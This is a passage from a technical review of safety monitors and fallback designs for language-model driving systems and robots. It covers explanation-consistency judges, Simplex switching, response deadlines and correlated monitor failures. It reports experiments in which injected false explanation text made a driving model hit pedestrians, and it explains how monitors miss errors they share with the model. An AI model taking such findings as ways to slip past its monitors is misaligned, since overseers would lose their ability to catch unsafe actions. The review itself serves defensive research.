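Yu and colleagues included two safety monitors that do not use the explanation. The time-headway monitor defines a region in front of the car that is as long as the distance the car covers in two seconds and widens by up to 6 metres on each side. It raises an alarm if another road user is inside the region. At 20 metres per second the region is 40 metres long, so the monitor will often raise alarms in ordinary dense traffic. It also does not account for kerbs or red lights, and uses the car's current speed instead of its planned path.

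SelfOracle checks for unfamiliar scenes using a neural network trained to compress and rebuild camera images of ordinary driving. The network rebuilds familiar scenes well and strange ones badly, so a large error suggests that the car is in a situation unlike those in training. The researchers trained it on about 126,000 simulated images and set the alarm level so that roughly 5% of ordinary driving would exceed it.

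The simulator may make SelfOracle look better than it is. When Alpamayo strays from the recorded route, AlpaSim has to generate views that no camera captured, and the visual flaws in them raise the error that SelfOracle measures. On a real road, the camera images would stay clean even as the car headed for the kerb, so the error would not rise for this reason. Unfamiliarity is also a poor guide to danger, because a carnival float is unfamiliar but may be harmless, and the model can ignore a red light that looks ordinary.

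Yu and colleagues treat both monitors as simple baselines. AlpaSim does not provide the traffic-light states and physical boundaries that stronger safety monitors need, so the comparison cannot show whether checking explanations is better than a good conventional monitor.

A changed explanation can be a sign of unfamiliar conditions. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the camera images from 1,996 recorded drives. It counted an alarm whenever the explanation from Alpamayo R1, the predecessor of Alpamayo 1.5, differed by even one word from the one it gave for the clean images. The alarm was meant to detect paths that had moved by more than 5 metres. With slight noise, it caught 79% of these and was false for 4% of the others. With the heaviest noise, it caught 63%, and the false-alarm rate rose to 27%.

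The 5-metre threshold corresponds to a typical shift of only about 0.6 metres per point, because the formula combines the differences at all 64 points of the path into one number. A shift of that size could matter when passing a cyclist, but the size of the shift does not measure danger.

A car could not use this alarm as tested, because it would have no clean image for comparison. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next, or training a small classifier to recognise unreliable ones, but they tested neither. They also found that the model's text was just as confident with corrupted images as with clean ones, so a monitor cannot rely on hedged wording as a warning.

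Another option is to ask a language model directly whether a scene is hazardous. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems using Introspective LLMs* (2025), a Princeton thesis, reports that the answers became more accurate when the prompt drew on prior knowledge. Asking the model can catch a hazard that SelfOracle would classify as ordinary, but it brings back the risk of hallucination.

### Choosing an action that fits the plan

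An alarm leaves the vehicle without a usable plan. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, instead have the model propose several actions and look for one that fits its explanation. Their method, SEAL, works with a robot arm that writes a short plan such as "pick up the soup":

1. The model generates ten possible sequences of movements for the same written plan.
2. A simulator predicts the outcome of each.
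3. GPT-4o compares an image of the predicted outcome with the plan and answers yes or no.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

SEAL completed 94% to 97% of familiar tabletop tasks. When the researchers changed the background and camera angle, success fell to 45%, still more than 17 percentage points ahead of the next-best method. On new combinations of learned tasks, testing ten candidates instead of one raised success by 15%.

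All of this took place in simulation, where SEAL could predict outcomes with the same simulator that ran the task. A car would have to forecast how other road users would react, which is much harder. Checking ten candidates took 347 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels about 7 metres. The car would also need a fallback in case no candidate passes.

SEAL also assumes that the written plan is right. This was reasonable for the robot, whose plans were correct in all the familiar tasks. It would be risky for Alpamayo, since a third of its explanations in the *Drive the Thoughts* sample were unsound. If the model misreads a sign and writes "turn right", choosing the path that best matches the text makes the car follow the wrong plan more closely.

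### What a second language model adds

A judge's independence depends on its inputs. The judges in Yu and colleagues' study receive text and numbers but no images, so a dirty lens cannot affect them directly. Without images, they also cannot detect when an explanation misdescribes the scene. If fog hides a pedestrian, Alpamayo may generate an explanation that the road is clear and a plan to drive on, and the judge will find the two consistent.

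A judge that also receives the images can check the explanation against the scene. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, divide this into a chain of links:

```
image → scene description → justification → manoeuvre → path
```

They check each link and compare the justification directly with the path. In a trial on 100 examples, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the majority of four human annotators between 87% and 95% of the time, depending on the link. Agreement was lowest on the first two links, which concern the description of the scene. A driving monitor most needs help with those two, because geometric checks can already test much of the last link.

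The researchers used Gemini's labels to train a smaller critic called Pinocchio, then used the critic to reward a driving model for consistent explanations. The model passed every check on 61% of its outputs, compared with 43% for a version trained only for path accuracy. But Gemini also graded these outputs. If Gemini consistently misses some kind of error, the critic learns to miss it too, and the grades will not show it.

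The same problem affects judges in vehicles. Two models that learned from similar images may fail to recognise the same unusual object, and two models that share a camera will both miss whatever the camera misses. They will then fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent. A judge is most useful when it has evidence that the driving model lacks, such as lidar measurements or a map. The lane data that improved all four judges came from a map.

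### Whether the explanation causes the path

Comparing the explanation with the path makes most sense if the explanation describes how the model chose the path. Foutter and colleagues distinguish "functional" reasoning, which improves driving, from "faithful" reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. In *Lost in Fog*, for example, letting Alpamayo R1 write its explanation reduced path errors by about 12%, but the extra computation might help regardless of what the explanation says.

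Consistency does not establish faithfulness either. Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model's outputs must pass the check at every link in the chain, provided the checks are perfect. But an unfaithful model could also pass, by calculating its path directly from the images and separately producing a matching explanation. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* notes that some driving models are built roughly this way, deriving both text and path from shared visual features.

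Changing only the explanation tests whether the model's planned path follows from it. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test in a driving simulator. On an empty road, they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's explanation with one that called for braking because of a car. The distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds fell by 0.39 metres on average. The effect accumulated as the vehicle drove, and after 5.9 seconds the vehicle was 20 metres behind its position in an unaltered run. An explanation that called for acceleration slightly increased the planned distance, so in both cases the plan changed as a faithful model's should.

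ORION, another driving model, failed the same test. One of its own explanations made it plan shorter movements, but the effect was almost the same after the researchers shuffled the words. Repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. Yet ORION's text and actions agreed more often than Alpamayo's. Text and actions can agree because both depend on the same input, even if neither affects the other.

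In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found a similar split on recordings of real drives. They altered the decision stated in the text and compared the effect on the path with the effect of blanking the cameras. For Alpamayo 1.5, altering the decision had 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. For a model called AutoVLA, the figure was only 1% to 10%, and deleting the text altogether had a larger effect. But when the text mentioned left or right, AutoVLA's path went to the stated side in 66 of 74 scenes, compared with 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5.

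The figure for Alpamayo may exaggerate the mismatch. The researchers judged whether the car moved left or right by where its path ended, apparently without allowing for bends in the road. A car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand curve will still end up to the right of its original heading, so this method would count it as moving right. *Drive the Thoughts* used lane data to correct this error.

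*CausalDriveBench* (2026) goes further and reports that Alpamayo 1.5's explanation had no measurable influence on the path it planned. Text that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration produced nearly identical paths as long as the model had either its camera images or a record of its recent motion.

These results conflict partly because of the test conditions. Nguyen and colleagues used simulated images unlike those in Alpamayo's training, which probably made the model interpret the images less well and rely more on the text. For that reason, they describe their measured effects as upper limits. The explanation therefore probably influences Alpamayo's path, usually weakly, but more strongly when the images give little guidance.

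That influence can be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and gave Alpamayo 1.5 false text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car hit the pedestrian in all four runs. When the pedestrian was in the middle of the lane, the car hit them in three of four runs, but it always stopped for a car blocking the lane. When the model used its own explanations instead, the car stopped every time. A consistency monitor would probably have missed these crashes, because the false text and the path agreed.

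A more faithful model's explanation therefore reveals more about why the car acted, but errors in that explanation can do more harm because the text has more influence on the car's path. A vehicle maker who trains for faithfulness should also add a check that compares the text with the scene.

### What a mismatch alarm tells an operator

A mismatch alarm means that a safety driver or remote operator can't rely on the explanation to predict what the car will do next. In the *Drive the Thoughts* sample, it also meant a higher chance of danger.

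The alarm does not identify which output is wrong. In one case, Alpamayo's explanation was that it would turn right to avoid cones blocking the left fork, but its path soon turned left. An operator who sees only the alarm cannot tell whether the car is heading for the cones or there are no cones. The operator has to look at the road, and may have only a few seconds to do so.

The right response to an alarm depends on how strict its threshold is. With Opus as the judge and an alarm only at the lowest score, the lane-aware monitor found 7 of the 26 mismatches and raised one false alarm. At a threshold of 4, it found all 26 but raised about 50 false alarms. Yu and colleagues suggest the strict setting for disruptive responses, such as a fallback manoeuvre, and the loose one for minor responses, such as saving the plan for review. Even when an alarm is correct, the path is usually safe, so asking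 the model for a new plan seems a better first response than hard braking, unless a physical check also fails.

The absence of an alarm from a consistency monitor is very little evidence that the model has read the scene correctly. When Foutter and colleagues edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 gave an appropriate explanation in only 17% of them. The edited images were unlike its training data, so the rate on real roads may be better. In one scene its explanation said that it would yield to a cyclist, but its path steered without slowing down. A consistency monitor could catch that mismatch, but not a case where the explanation never mentions the cyclist and the path continues straight ahead, because the two don't contradict each other.

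## Choosing a fallback and switching to it in time

Even a correct alarm comes too late if the vehicle no longer has room to carry out its fallback. A car whose fallback is to brake hard can switch later than one whose fallback is to pull over gently, so engineers have to choose the fallback before they can work out how fast the monitor must be.

### The last safe moment to switch

Suppose a car is travelling at 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h), and a language model's plan would take it into a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead. The fallback is to brake in lane at 6 metres per second squared. With *D* for the distance to the obstacle, *v* for the speed and *a* for the braking rate:

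```
stopping distance                =  v²/(2a)           =  16.1 m
time before braking must begin   =  (D − v²/(2a))/v   =  (40 − 16.1)/13.9  =  1.72 s

detection + decision + actuation  ≤  1.72 s
```

The monitor must detect the problem, the switch must select the fallback, and the brakes must respond, all within 1.72 seconds. If the brakes need 0.2 seconds to build pressure, the software has 1.52 seconds. A car that starts braking half a second too late hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second (33 km/h).

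Gentler braking has to start earlier. Braking at 3 metres per second squared takes 32 metres, which leaves 0.56 seconds before braking must begin. At 2 metres per second squared the car needs 48 metres, so it cannot stop in time even if it brakes as soon as the obstacle comes into view. A wet road that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared shortens the time available for hard braking from 1.72 seconds to 1.14. Engineers who replace hard braking with gentler braking must therefore make the monitor react sooner, which usually means more false alarms.

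The total time available is the fault-tolerant time interval, a term from ISO 26262, the main international standard on dangerous faults in vehicle electronics. The interval runs from the moment a fault occurs to the earliest moment at which harm could follow if no safety mechanism acts. Here the fault is the model's plan and the hazardous event is the collision, so the interval is the 2.88 seconds the car needs to cover 40 metres at a steady speed. Braking takes up the last 16.1 metres, which the car would cover in 1.16 seconds at that speed, leaving the 1.72 seconds for everything else.

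In this example, even a perfectly accurate alarm cannot prevent the collision if its lead time is less than 1.16 seconds, although braking would still make the impact less severe.

### Why the fallback must be ready before the model answers

Lin and colleagues measured how long each part of SanDRA takes on recorded city scenes. They ran GPT-4o in the cloud and a small version of Alibaba's open model Qwen3 on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. They give the small model's size as 8 billion parameters in one place and 0.8 billion in another. The table applies their average times to the car in the example.

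| Step | Average time | Distance covered at 13.9 m/s | Time left out of 1.72 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying the manoeuvres | 0.033 s | 0.5 m | 1.69 s |
| Answer from the small local model | 0.67 s | 9.3 m | 1.05 s |
| Answer from GPT-4o | 5.56 s | 77 m | none |

The check and the small model would both finish well before the car reached the obstacle, but GPT-4o would be little more than halfway through an average answer. For its answer to be useful, the obstacle would have to come into view about 97 metres away.

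GPT-4o dates from 2024, and purpose-built models are much faster. The 99 milliseconds NVIDIA reported for Alpamayo-R1 would use only a small part of the budget. But these figures are averages or typical values, and a safety deadline must hold for the slowest answer. Lin and colleagues left outliers and any runs over 30 seconds out of their plot of running times, so it doesn't show the worst case.

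The measurements also limit what SanDRA's collision-free runs on the simulated motorway can show. The car made a new decision every 0.2 seconds of simulated time, far faster than GPT-4o could answer, so the simulation must have paused while the model answered. The runs therefore show what the checks achieve when the model's answer takes no simulated time.

Real traffic doesn't pause, and a car that began to compute its fallback only after the model had failed to answer would add that computation to a budget it had already spent. SanDRA avoids this by computing the fail-safe trajectory in parallel with the model's answer. A car built this way goes through the same steps in every cycle:

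1. It starts with a fallback that the monitor has already verified.
2. It queries the model, starts a timer, and computes a new fallback from the latest measurements.
3. If the answer arrives in time and passes a check against the current scene, the car follows it.
4. If the timer runs out or the check fails, the car carries out the fallback it already has.

Timers and stored plans only help if the computer runs them on time. A neural network that shares a processor with the monitor can slow the monitor down when both are busy. Nesti and colleagues separate them with a hypervisor, a program that divides one chip into isolated virtual machines. The neural network runs on Linux in one virtual machine. The other runs a real-time operating system with the monitor, the backup controller, and the sensor and motor software. If the network hangs or crashes, the backup controller can still send commands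 to the motors on schedule.

### When to switch and when to switch back

A Simplex switch needs one condition for entering the fallback and another for leaving it. Let *R* be the set of all states from which the fallback can still keep the vehicle safe:

```
enter the fallback if    the vehicle could leave R before the next check
                         and the switching delay are over

return to the model if   the state has stayed inside a smaller set R′ for a set time,
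                         the minimum dwell time has passed,
                         and the model's latest proposal passes the check
```

The entry condition looks ahead because the switch must happen while the car is still inside *R*. With a check every 0.1 seconds and brakes that take 0.2 seconds to respond, the example car travels another 4.2 metres before it starts to slow, so the monitor has to switch at least 4.2 metres early.

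Engineers can calculate *R* for simple machines. Nesti and colleagues did this for an upright pendulum, using a method that yields a region from which the backup controller is certain to restore balance. For a small rover, they found it too difficult to write equations for every unsafe situation, so they set a safety envelope, which can limit the vehicle's speed and its distance from obstacles. A car on a public road is more like the rover, so its entry condition is usually based on a simplified model such as the safe-distance formula.

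The set of states in which the switch returns control to the language model must be smaller than the set in which the model may keep control, because a shared boundary makes the system oscillate. For example, a car at 25 metres per second may need a gap of 36 metres when the model's plan is to follow at 35. The fallback brakes until the gap exceeds 36 metres, the switch hands control back, the model's plan closes the gap, and the fallback brakes again. Handing control back only at 42 metres stops the oscillation. This use of two thresholds is called hysteresis.

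A minimum dwell time also prevents rapid switching by keeping the fallback in control for, say, one second after every alarm. Braking at 6 metres per second squared for that second slows the car by 22 km/h, even if the alarm was false. The dwell time must delay only the return of control to the model. If it also applied after the model regained control, the switch might have to ignore a new alarm until the time was up.

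Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable if engineers don't handle it properly. This can happen even when each controller works well alone. Suppose the model steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers back to the middle of the lane. A car that alternates between them may drive straight at the obstacle. A correct entry condition prevents this collision because it ensures that every handover happens while the fallback can still succeed. However, engineers rarely know *R* exactly for a road vehicle.

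Nesti and colleagues also mention blending, in which control passes gradually from one controller to the other. This makes the handover smoother for passengers, but a mixture of two safe commands can be dangerous. If one controller swerves left around an obstacle and the other swerves right, the mixture can steer the vehicle straight into it.

A return condition based on distance alone is also too weak after some faults. If a dirty lens caused the alarm, the gap to the next vehicle can recover while the lens stays dirty. The monitor can keep checking the model's proposals while the fallback drives, and return control to the model only after enough consecutive proposals pass.

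### Asking for a new plan before overriding

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to reduce how often the fallback has to act. They start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a simple lidar program looks for obstacles that the neural network has missed. The program is proven to detect any obstacle above a minimum height that depends on distance, and this gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop. It can only respond by braking to a standstill, and because it has no lane information, it also brakes for objects beside the road.

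Synergistic Simplex lets the planner and the safety layer exchange information. If a proposed action breaks a safety constraint, the safety layer sends the constraint (the obstacle's position, for example) to the planner and requests a new action. The car carries out the new action if it passes the check and otherwise brakes, which is the verified fallback. Safety therefore doesn't depend on how well the planner uses the information.

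The proof does not cover how long the new plan takes. In the worked example, the small local model's answer and its check take 0.70 seconds on average. Two rounds take 1.41 seconds, which just fits into the 1.52 seconds that remain after allowing for the brakes. The car could therefore request one new plan but not two, and a slow answer would have to trigger the brakes at once. In a simulator test of this link, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs with an undetected obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner began a lane change before the car reached the zone in which the safety layer brakes.

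In the other direction, the network sends its estimate of the lane boundaries to the safety layer, which brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane and releases the throttle for those in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues tested this in ten runs per system, with an obstacle parked close to the car's lane. The car completed the route in one run with Perception Simplex and in seven with the shared lane data. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time without a safety layer, and either safety layer stopped it every time.

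Safety standards generally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified output, and the paper argues for an exception when the shared function is independent of the one being guarded. Lane detection qualifies, in its view, because lane and obstacle detection don't use each other's results. The exception has a price when both fail at once. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane error leads directly to unsafe driving, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. If both errors occur, the chance of unsafe driving is:

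```
no safety layer:       f₁ + f₂·(1 − f₁)
Perception Simplex:    f₁
Synergistic Simplex:   f₁ + f₂·f₃·(1 − f₁)
```

If all three are 0.5, the results are 75%, 50% and 62.5%. In the experiments, one neural network supplied both the lanes and the obstacles, so a disturbance to the whole network could well cause both errors at the same time.

The tests were also easy, with clear weather and no other traffic. The proof covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. The lidar took two measurements per second, and a car at 13.9 metres per second travels 7 metres between them. The tests did not use a language model, though the method would work with one that accepts constraints in its prompt and answers quickly enough.

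### Keeping several fallbacks open during a slow answer

A large model may be too slow to steer around an obstacle but still useful for choosing among fallbacks. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues introduced a design for this, called AESOP, in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024). It pairs a fast anomaly detector with a slow language model, and a planner keeps more than one fallback available until the slow model answers.

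The detector uses a small language model to turn a description of the current scene into an embedding, then compares it with stored embeddings from earlier, uneventful operation. It raises an alarm if even the closest matches are too different. On a small onboard computer, detecting the objects in the scene takes about 0.025 seconds and computing the embedding takes about 0.028. In tests on written scene descriptions, the detector recognised anomalies more accurately than GPT-4, provided the stored examples covered enough of the ordinary things a robot might see.

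Sinha and colleagues point out that the detector flags observations that differ from past experience, whether or not they indicate a failure. They set its threshold so that about 5% of ordinary observations would exceed it. The slow model then decides whether an anomaly matters and, if so, which fallback to use.

For a delivery drone, the fallbacks might be landing in a field or landing in a car park. The planner computes a normal path and one recovery path per fallback, under three conditions:

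```
each recovery path ends in its own safe region within T time steps
all recovery paths are identical for the first K steps
the normal path shares its first step with the recovery paths
```

*K* is the maximum number of steps the slow model may take to answer. When the detector raises an alarm, the drone follows the shared part of the recovery paths, usually descending and slowing down. When the answer arrives, the drone takes the chosen branch or returns to its normal path. Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner has a solution at the start and the model answers within *K* steps, the drone will reach the chosen region in time.

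In 500 simulated scenarios, the AESOP planner had a 100% success rate in getting the drone to the region that the language model had chosen. A planner that looked for a recovery path only after the model answered succeeded in 15% of cases, and one that kept recovery paths available but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23%. Most of the benefit came from keeping the fallback feasible until the model answered, rather than just having one ready.

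That perfect result depends on *K*, which the researchers set to 1.5 seconds based on published response times. When they measured GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning on their own hardware, it took 18.88 seconds on average, longer than the planner's 4-second horizon. GPT-3.5 took 3.10 seconds. A drone with a safe place to hover can wait 18.88 seconds, but a car at 13.9 metres per second would travel 262 metres in that time, so it would have to stop or slow to a crawl and would have few choices left when the answer came.

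Shorter answers save time but are less accurate. Sinha and colleagues gave GPT-4 written descriptions of anomalies an air taxi might encounter. It recognised 65% of the dangerous ones when it answered immediately and 89% when it reasoned step by step, but its false alarms rose from 6% to 10%. Current models are faster and more capable, but the trade-off remains, so designers have to set *K* from measured worst-case response times. They also need a default branch for answers that arrive later than *K*, because the proof doesn't cover late answers.

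### Predicting violations earlier

An earlier alarm would relax all of these deadlines. ProbGuard, the method that warns when the estimated chance of staying safe becomes too low, is an attempt to provide one. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues describe each moment of a drive by a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a red light is ahead and whether the car has stopped. Each combination of facts is a state. Software counts how often one state followed another in recorded runs, and uses the counts to calculate the chance of staying safe:

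```
p(s → s′)   =  recorded steps from s to s′ / all recorded steps from s
P_safe(s)   =  sum over all s′ of  p(s → s′) · P_safe(s′)

P_safe = 0 after a violation, and 1 after a safely completed run
```

In a left-turn scenario, the estimated risk of a collision was 47% when the car was moving very slowly and no vehicle with priority was ahead. It rose to 57% when a vehicle with priority was ahead. The chances of staying safe were therefore 53% and 43%. A monitor that raises an alarm when the chance of staying safe falls below 50% would do so only in the more dangerous state. With a threshold of 70% it would raise an alarm in both states, and with 30% in neither.

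The table gives the average warning in seconds before each violation, along with the share of false alarms on separate safe runs.

| Scenario | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop at an amber light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Failing to stop at a red light, scenario A | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Failing to stop at a red light, scenario B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
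| Failing to stop at a red light, scenario C | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision while turning left | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision in another scenario | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Failing to give way in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting at which the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so it is useless in practice. At the only setting without false alarms, the monitor warned before all seven violations, but three of the warnings came less than a second ahead. In the worked example, braking alone needs 1.16 seconds of lead time and ProbGuard needs another 0.1 seconds to compute, so those three warnings would have come too late.

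The estimates rest on only 30 recorded runs per scenario. The researchers calculate that a statistical guarantee for driving would need between 185 and 1,016 runs. The driving software, Apollo, combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model.

ProbGuard was also tested in a simulated household where a language model, GPT-4o-mini, controlled a robot. Without the monitor, the robot completed 59% of its tasks, and 41% of tasks had unsafe outcomes. When every alarm at the strictest setting stopped the robot, unsafe outcomes fell to 3%, but the robot completed only 10% of its tasks. When the alarm instead added a warning to the model's prompt, unsafe outcomes fell to 14% and the robot completed 48%. Asking for a new plan in this way preserved most of the robot's usefulness, but nothing ensured that the model followed the warning. Synergistic Simplex addresses this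 problem by checking the new plan and keeping a verified fallback available.

### Where and how to stop

Braking in lane is the usual fallback because it is quick and needs little information. The alternatives are often better for everyone on the road, but they need more time or working sensors.

| Fallback | What it needs from 13.9 m/s | What it depends on | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 16 m and 2.3 s at 6 m/s² | Brakes and grip | Rear-end collision; a blocked road |
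| Pull over | At least 48 m and 7 s at 2 m/s² | Sensors that can find a free space and a safe way to it | Crossing a cycle lane or another traffic lane after a fault |
| Continue slowly | 1.2 s of hard braking to halve the speed | A clear enough view to stop within it | Something the car still can't detect |
| Remote human help | A car that is already safe while it waits | A connection and a free operator | Delay, or a misreading of the scene |

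A parked robotaxi can stop an ambulance from reaching a patient. Proofs for fail-safe trajectories typically treat a stationary car as permanently safe, which is reasonable if collisions are the only concern. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), demanded that companies find solutions by the end of the month because driverless cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances, according to Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. The agency's head described a "clear pattern", as reported in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

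The letter was about driverless cars in general and is not evidence about language models, but more monitoring can make the problem worse. If a car stops whenever a check is uncertain, a false alarm outside a fire station can leave it blocking a fire engine. Anomaly detectors are especially likely to raise alarms at emergency scenes because those scenes are unusual.

A monitor could include a rule against stopping in the path of an emergency vehicle, but the software would have to detect that vehicle and work out which way it needs to go. Even with this rule, the car has to brake when the hazard is metres away. Otherwise, it has time to look for a place to pull over, unless the fault has disabled the sensors it would use.

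Continuing slowly can be safer than it sounds, because lower speed leaves more time to act. At half the speed, the car has 5.2 seconds before it must brake for the obstacle 40 metres ahead, instead of 1.72. It can also clear a junction or level crossing before stopping.

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Combating Partial Perception Deficit in Autonomous Driving with Multimodal LLM Commonsense*, propose this kind of response for a car that has lost part of its camera view. Their system, LLM-RCO, takes over from the normal driving software:

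1. A language model infers from earlier images what the missing area might contain, such as an oncoming cyclist.
2. It plans either to move cautiously or to stop, observe and then move, and attaches a condition to each action.
3. A rule-based program checks the conditions before each action. It demands a new plan if the missing area has shifted, and treats the hazard as immediate if missing areas and nearby road users fill more than 5% of the image.
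4. A language model sets limits for the vehicle's controls to suit the weather, light and traffic.

Planning several actions ahead means the car doesn't have to wait for a language model at every step. In simulation, about half of LLM-RCO's actions kept the speed constant, about 40% slowed the car and 10% sped it up.

Hu and colleagues hid one kind of object at a time from two driving systems. They scored each system by the share of the route it completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic offences. One system, InterFuser, scored 71 out of 100 with a full view and 15 with pedestrians hidden. LLM-RCO raised the score with pedestrians hidden to 20, a gain no larger than the variation between runs. With bicycles hidden, LLM-RCO raised the score from 36 to 42. When they limited each test to 30 minutes, including the models' computing time, InterFuser's gain with pedestrians hidden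 fell to less than three points.

These results don't show that proceeding cautiously is safer than stopping, because the experiment compared LLM-RCO only with driving software that carried on as though nothing were missing. It didn't test a car that braked when it lost its view. The experiment also gave LLM-RCO the location of the hidden areas. A camera fault may leave a visible blank patch, but a network that overlooks a pedestrian leaves no mark in the image. LLM-RCO also puts a language model inside the fallback, whereas Simplex requires a fallback that is simpler and more trustworthy than the system it replaces. An engineer could still use LLM-RCO for the gentler response, with a verified emergency stop as a backup.

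A remote operator can understand a police officer's gesture or a firefighter's shouted instruction. But the operator needs a working connection and several seconds to take in the scene, so can't meet a 1.72-second deadline. The car needs another fallback to keep it safe in the meantime, and that fallback determines where it waits. If it brakes in lane at the first alarm, it may already be blocking the ambulance by the time the operator answers.

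## Keeping the monitor independent of the model and safe from manipulated inputs

A fallback that is ready in time is useless if the monitor never raises an alarm, which can happen when the fault that misled the model also misleads the monitor. Suppose a language-model component makes a dangerous error 10⁻⁵ times an hour (once in 100,000 hours) and its monitor misses one such error in 1,000. If the misses are unrelated to the causes of the errors, a dangerous output gets through 10⁻⁸ times an hour. Now suppose that 5% of the errors have a cause that also defeats the monitor:

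```
independent:  10⁻⁵ × 0.001                  =  1.0 × 10⁻⁸ per hour
5% shared:    10⁻⁵ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001)  =  5.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour
```

The rate is now about fifty times higher. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, an undetected error would occur about every 200 days instead of every 27 years. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the other 95% of errors would only reduce the rate from 5.1 to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷, while halving the shared 5% would almost halve the rate.

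These figures are illustrative, but assuming a shared 5% is not pessimistic, because the monitor still reduces the error rate by a factor of about 20. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which different people wrote programs for the same task. On average, adding a second program reduced failures by a factor of ten to a hundred, which is less than would be expected if the programs failed independently. One explanation is that some cases are hard for everybody, so programmers make similar mistakes even when they work separately.

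### What the model and the monitor can share

A shared sensor is the most obvious reason a model and its monitor might fail together. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that traditional monitors check a system's decisions but often assume its estimate of the surroundings is correct. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, a monitor that uses the same list of objects will approve a path through that pedestrian.

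A monitor that shares processed data with the model can also fail from the same fault. In the design by Bansal and colleagues, a lidar-based safety layer guards against a neural network missing obstacles. They prove that the safety layer must not use any data on which the network depends. Suppose a fault in image preprocessing makes the network miss an obstacle, and the safety layer also uses the preprocessed images. The chance of unsafe driving is then the chance that the missed obstacle leads to unsafe driving multiplied by the chance that the fault also misleads the safety layer. If both are 50%, the result is 25%. The chance of unsafe driving would be zero if the safety layer used only its own working lidar.

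Maps cause a similar problem. If the planner and the monitor both use a map that lacks the latest roadworks, the monitor will accept a planned route through them. Training data is harder to separate. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) points out that monitors which watch a network's inputs, outputs or internal layers all rely on the training data. If that data contains no overturned lorries, neither the network nor its monitor will have learned to recognise one.

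Retraining the model can also create new shared failures. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks in computer traffic, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But it misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test cases that it had previously classified correctly. In a car, an updated camera network might stop recognising objects that the lidar also has trouble detecting. The researchers did not observe this in a vehicle, but their result is a good reason to measure shared failures again after every update.

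The neural network and its monitor can also fail together if they share a computer. A hypervisor keeps a crash in the network from crashing the monitor, but if both run on the same chip, they both stop when the chip fails.

Shared design assumptions are the hardest cause of joint failure to notice because no component is faulty. If the planner and the monitor both assume the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, both are wrong on ice, however many sensors the car has. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the safety standard IEC 61508 therefore requires an analysis of common-cause failures as well as sufficient independence.

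### Using one language model to check another

Choosing a judge from a different developer seems an easy way to gain independence, but it may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether written claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

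```
p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))
```

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about the average the researchers measured for the models' written answers, they would both accept 2.1%.

They also read verdicts from the models' internal activations. The correlation by one method was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% in same-family pairs to 8.9% in mixed pairs. The mixed pairs did slightly worse by another method. The formula explains this, since a more diverse judge helps little if it makes more errors of its own. More accurate models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)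 found that their errors are more strongly correlated.

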